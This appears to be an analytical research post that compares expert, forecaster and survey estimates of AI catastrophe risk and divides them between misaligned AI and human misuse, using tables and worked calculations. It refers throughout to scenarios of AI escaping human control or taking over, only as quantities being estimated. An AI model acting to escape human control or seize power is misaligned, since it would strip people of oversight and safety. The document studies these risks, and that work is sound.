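*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 72% of respondents ranked misuse of AI by adversaries, for instance to make biological or cyber weapons, among their top three concerns. 33% expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so they don't show how the total risk divides between misuse and misalignment.

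Users of the forecasting website Metaculus have estimated the risk from AI malfunction alone. In January 2025, the median forecast of 135 forecasters on the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was a 75% chance of a malfunction that kills at least 100 people or does $1 billion of damage.

The last column of the table gives the human-directed share, which is the human-directed figure divided by the sum of the human-directed and AI-directed figures. This share leaves out causes that nobody directs, such as mistakes and races between developers.

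| Community | Source and year | Event | Deadline | AI-directed | Human-directed | Human-directed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe conference | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | 5% for both together | – | No split |
| Existential-risk researcher | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | At most 3.3% | At most 25% |
| AI safety researchers | *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, assumed to happen | None | 46% | 31% | 40% |
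| AI safety researchers | Bensinger, 2021 | Drastically less valuable future | None | 30% | Not asked | No split |
| AI safety researcher | Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | Over 10% | Not given | No split |
| AI safety researcher | Christiano, 2023 | Most people die | Ten years after powerful AI | 11% | At most 9% | At most 45% |
| AI safety researcher | Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years after powerful AI | 22% | At most 24% | At most 52% |
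| AI safety researcher | Greenblatt, 2025 | AI development goes catastrophically wrong | None | 35% | At most 15% | At most 30% |
| AI safety researcher | Davidson, 2025 | Coup in the United States | 30 years | Not given | 10% | No split |
| AI safety leaders | Summit survey, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% for all causes | – | No split |
| AI researchers who doubt takeover | Belrose and Pope, 2023 | Catastrophic takeover | None | 1% | Not given | No split |
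| AI company head | Amodei, 2023 | Catastrophe for civilisation | None | 10–25% for both together | – | No split |
| AI pioneer | Hinton, 2025 | AI decides it doesn't need people | None | 10–20% | Not given | No split |
| Machine-learning researchers | AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% for both together | – | No split |
| Machine-learning researchers | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Main worry about AI | None | 4–7% of answers | 10.6–20.5% of answers | 60–84% of worries |
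| Superforecasters | 2022 tournament | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | 2.13% for both together | – | No split |
| AI experts | 2022 tournament | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | 12% for both together | – | No split |
| Broad expert panel | Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or similar | 2030 | About 17% | 21% | About 55% |
| Broad expert panel | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | 2% (slow AI progress) or 10% (rapid) for both together | – | No split |
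| National security professionals | IST, 2026 | Separate questions | Ten years for loss of control | 33% of people expect loss of control | 72% of people rank misuse in their top three | No split |
| Website forecasters | Metaculus, 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 75% | Not asked | No split |
| Language models | Kauk, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% for both together | – | No split |

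### Working out the shares

Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10. Misuse would therefore account for at most 25% of these two risks combined, and only if someone used AI to make every one of those pandemics. His total of 1 in 6 leaves about seven percentage points for everything except unaligned AI. Even if AI misuse accounted for all of that, including every nuclear war and every unforeseen danger, it would make up about 40% of the total.

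The safety researchers surveyed in 2020 were given two scenarios about people and three about misaligned AI. The two about people received 31 ÷ (31 + 46) = 40% of the combined estimates. The 31 and 46 come from the middle of the published range of means, and the ends of the range give 36% to 44%. Respondents who treated all five scenarios alike would also have produced 40%, and partition dependence may have moved some of them toward equal estimates.

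Christiano's and Greenblatt's figures are upper limits on misuse's share of the risk, because the risk they assign to causes other than misalignment includes futures that go wrong without anyone intending harm. Greenblatt's is 15 ÷ (15 + 35) = 30%. The London survey of machine-learning researchers measured worries rather than risk. Misuse's share of those worries is between 10.6 ÷ (10.6 + 7) = 60% and 20.5 ÷ (20.5 + 4) = 84%, depending on how many answers fell into two categories.

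In the Delphi study, the human-directed share is 21 ÷ (21 + 17), or 55%. Varying only the figure for weapons and cyberattacks across its confidence interval gives shares from 47% to 62%. The choice of categories for each side matters more. Counting power centralisation as human-directed raises the share to 39 ÷ 56, or 70%. Leaving it out and counting "dangerous capabilities" as AI-directed lowers the share to 21 ÷ 59.5, or 35%. These last two calculations add overlapping figures, so neither is a real estimate, but the panel's answers are evidently consistent with a wide range of splits.

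### Does misuse matter more for smaller and nearer disasters?

In all the estimates for existential catastrophe, misuse accounts for about half the risk or less. In the two sources that cover smaller harms, the Delphi study and the London survey, it accounts for more than half. One explanation is that misuse makes up a larger share of the risk when the harm threshold is lower, because weapons can kill a million people without ending humanity. Its share may also be larger over shorter periods, because criminals can already use today's AI.

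Two groups answered at more than one threshold, which allows a partial test. Neither gave a figure for AI misuse, but both forecast engineered pandemics, which can stand in for it. These are the shares that engineered pandemics take of the combined figure for pandemics and AI:

| Deaths | Conference attendees, 2008 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% | Not asked |
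| At least 1 billion (2008) or a tenth of humanity (2022) | 10 ÷ 15 = 67% | 0.8 ÷ 2.93 = 27% |
| Extinction | 2 ÷ 7 = 29% | 0.01 ÷ 0.39 = 3% |

The share falls as the threshold rises in both columns. The same people answered every row of a column, so differences between respondents can't explain the fall. The conference attendees' share was more than twice the superforecasters' at about the same number of deaths, and about ten times as high for extinction. Differences in who answered and the 14 years between the surveys seem to matter about as much as the threshold.

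Pandemics are only a rough proxy for AI misuse, since some would involve no AI and misuse could also take the form of war or dictatorship. Christiano's figures show the opposite pattern. Human-directed causes account for at most 45% of his estimated risk that most people die and at most 52% of his estimated risk that humanity loses its future, because a future can go permanently wrong without mass death.

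Nobody has published a split for two different deadlines, so it is harder to test how the deadline affects it. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe was 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100, which puts less than 1/200 of the risk in the first eight years. If they had spread their 0.8% for engineered pathogens evenly over the 78 years to 2100, about 0.08 percentage points would fall before 2030. Engineered pathogens would then make up 89% of the combined risk from pathogens and AI by 2030, but 27% by 2100.

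That large shift depends on assuming the risk is spread evenly over time and on expecting dangerous AI to arrive late. In the rapid-progress scenario of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert put the risk at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100, so a tenth of the risk falls in the first 6% of the period. For someone with those beliefs, a short deadline would raise misuse's share of the risk only slightly.

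Lower thresholds also include more accidents. The Metaculus forecasters gave 75% to a harmful malfunction within seven years, and most malfunctions would presumably be mistakes by AI systems that have no aims of their own. If these are counted as "AI-directed", misuse's share could fall as the threshold drops. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a much lower probability, at most 25%, to an AI-driven event by 2031. Its money threshold was a hundred times higher, at $100 billion, although its death threshold was only 50.

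The main table can't show whether the splits differ because of the size of the harm or the choice of respondents. The Delphi study is the only source with a low threshold for harm, a five-year deadline and a probability for both causes. It is also the only one of the six that asked a broad panel for probabilities. The splits for existential catastrophe all come from a small group of people who study that risk.

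The 2020 survey and the Delphi study differ by 15 points, and differences in respondents' jobs alone could produce a gap that large. In the 2020 survey, respondents gave slightly higher estimates to the risks closest to their own work, about 15% versus 10% by Astral Codex Ten's rough reading of the graphs. If policy people gave 15% to each of the two human-directed scenarios and 10% to each of the three misalignment ones, and technical people did the reverse, the human-directed share would be 30 ÷ 60, or 50%, among policy people and 20 ÷ 65, or 31%, among technical people. The two groups would differ by 19 points even with the same question, event and deadline.

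To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need either one group to divide the risk at several thresholds and deadlines or several groups to answer the same question.

### Who answered

People who think AI could end humanity are more likely to take a job preventing it, which probably explains much of the difference in totals. The AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit gave a median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment from any cause. Machine-learning researchers gave 10% for the same outcomes from AI, and superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. The superforecasters' figure is lower partly because their question left out disempowerment.

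Selection bias changes the split only if the experts who respond are more worried about one risk relative to the other. Saeri and colleagues tracked invitations to 826 experts, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey, and also let people nominate themselves. They warn that experts who volunteer may be more concerned about AI than others. If volunteers worry more about all AI risks, the figures for weapons and misalignment both rise and their 55% split barely changes. A bigger problem for the split is that different experts rated weapons and misalignment, and one group may have exaggerated its risk more than the other did.

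The national security professionals' concern about misuse is also unsurprising, since their job is to watch adversaries. IST asked them about threats to U.S. national security, which steers answers toward misuse too. But a third of them expected an irreversible loss of control within ten years, so their profession has not made them dismiss the danger from AI itself.

Ord's estimate is 10%, as are the median estimates of safety researchers in 2020, machine-learning researchers in 2024 and language models. The means differ more, at 23% for the safety researchers, 18.3% for the machine-learning researchers and 10.2% for the models. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* warned that people could anchor too strongly on his numbers, and language models learn from what people have written. If many people did anchor on them, the agreement among the four is weaker evidence than it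 looks.

### What they were asked

Differences in question wording probably explain most of the apparent disagreement about causes between machine-learning researchers and language models. Asked what would cause extinction or disempowerment, the models mostly named loss of control. The researchers in the London survey were asked about their main worry about AI, and they named deliberate harm more often. A researcher could give both answers without contradiction. Nobody has asked the two groups the same question about causes, so there is no good evidence that they disagree.

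The 2022 tournament's questions counted only deaths, so a superforecaster who thought a lasting dictatorship was the most likely AI disaster could not report that view. The group's low totals therefore don't show that its members think people will use AI responsibly.

Safety researchers' definitions of the human-directed part differ almost as much as their numbers. Ord's covers pandemics, the 2020 survey's covers wars and misuse, and Christiano's covers everything except AI takeover. Their shares of 25%, 40% and 52% rise as the category gets wider, as one would expect even if they all held the same beliefs.

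### How fast they expect AI to improve

Beliefs about the pace of AI differ sharply between communities. These are the median years by which each group expects AGI:

| Group | Median year | What counts as AGI |
|---|---|---|
| National security professionals | 2032 | Respondents' best guess |
| AI safety leaders | 2033 | AI that can do over 90% of 2025 jobs better and more cheaply |
| Superforecasters | 2047 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens by 2100 |
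| Experts on the same panel | 2050 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens by 2100 |

The panel put the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so the same people see more danger in faster progress. However, expected AGI dates explained little of the difference between people's risk estimates at the 2026 summit. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation between date and risk was −0.25, so the dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

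Superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do, yet they still give a lower probability of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on timelines, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. In 2022, superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than experts did, which seemed a natural explanation for their low risk estimates. But their median probability of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.73% then and 0.88% in 2026, although the two panels may have had different members. They seem to have changed their minds about how fast AI improves without becoming much more worried about catastrophe.

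How fast people expect AI to progress could still affect how they divide the risk, since faster progress would shorten the period when misuse is the only serious danger. But the national security professionals and the safety leaders expect AGI at almost the same time, and the safety leaders wanted more work on human takeover and slightly less on misaligned AI, so expecting AGI soon evidently doesn't always lead people to put misalignment first.

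### Turning one total into a split

AI Impacts published a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the machine-learning researchers' 2024 estimate. The mean is more suitable for working out how much of that estimate comes from misaligned AI, because the medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the whole.

She then needs shares from somewhere else, since the researchers didn't give any. The 2020 survey of safety researchers is the closest match, because it also asked about an existential catastrophe with no deadline. Its shares were 46% for misaligned AI, 31% for people and 23% for other causes:

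18.3 × 0.46 = 8.4 points for misaligned AI

18.3 × 0.31 = 5.7 points for people

18.3 × 0.23 = 4.2 points for other causes

This assumes that machine-learning researchers in 2024 would have divided the risk as safety researchers did in 2020, and that worried and unworried respondents would divide it the same way. If the people with the highest totals attribute a larger share of the risk to misalignment than others do, the 8.4 figure is too low, because they contribute most to the mean.

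She can check how much the borrowed shares matter by keeping other causes at 4.2 points and dividing the remaining 14.1 points differently:

| Human-directed share of the 14.1 points | Misaligned AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, Ord's ceiling | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| 40%, the 2020 survey | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| 55%, the Delphi study | 6.3 | 7.8 |

The comparison also depends on whether war counts as misuse. The 2020 survey listed war separately, and respondents gave it about the same probability as other misuse, so excluding it would cut the 5.7 points for misuse to about 2.8. Only the Delphi share puts misuse ahead of misalignment, but it comes from five-year forecasts of far smaller disasters. For extinction or permanent disempowerment, 8.4 points for misalignment and 5.7 for misuse are the better estimates.
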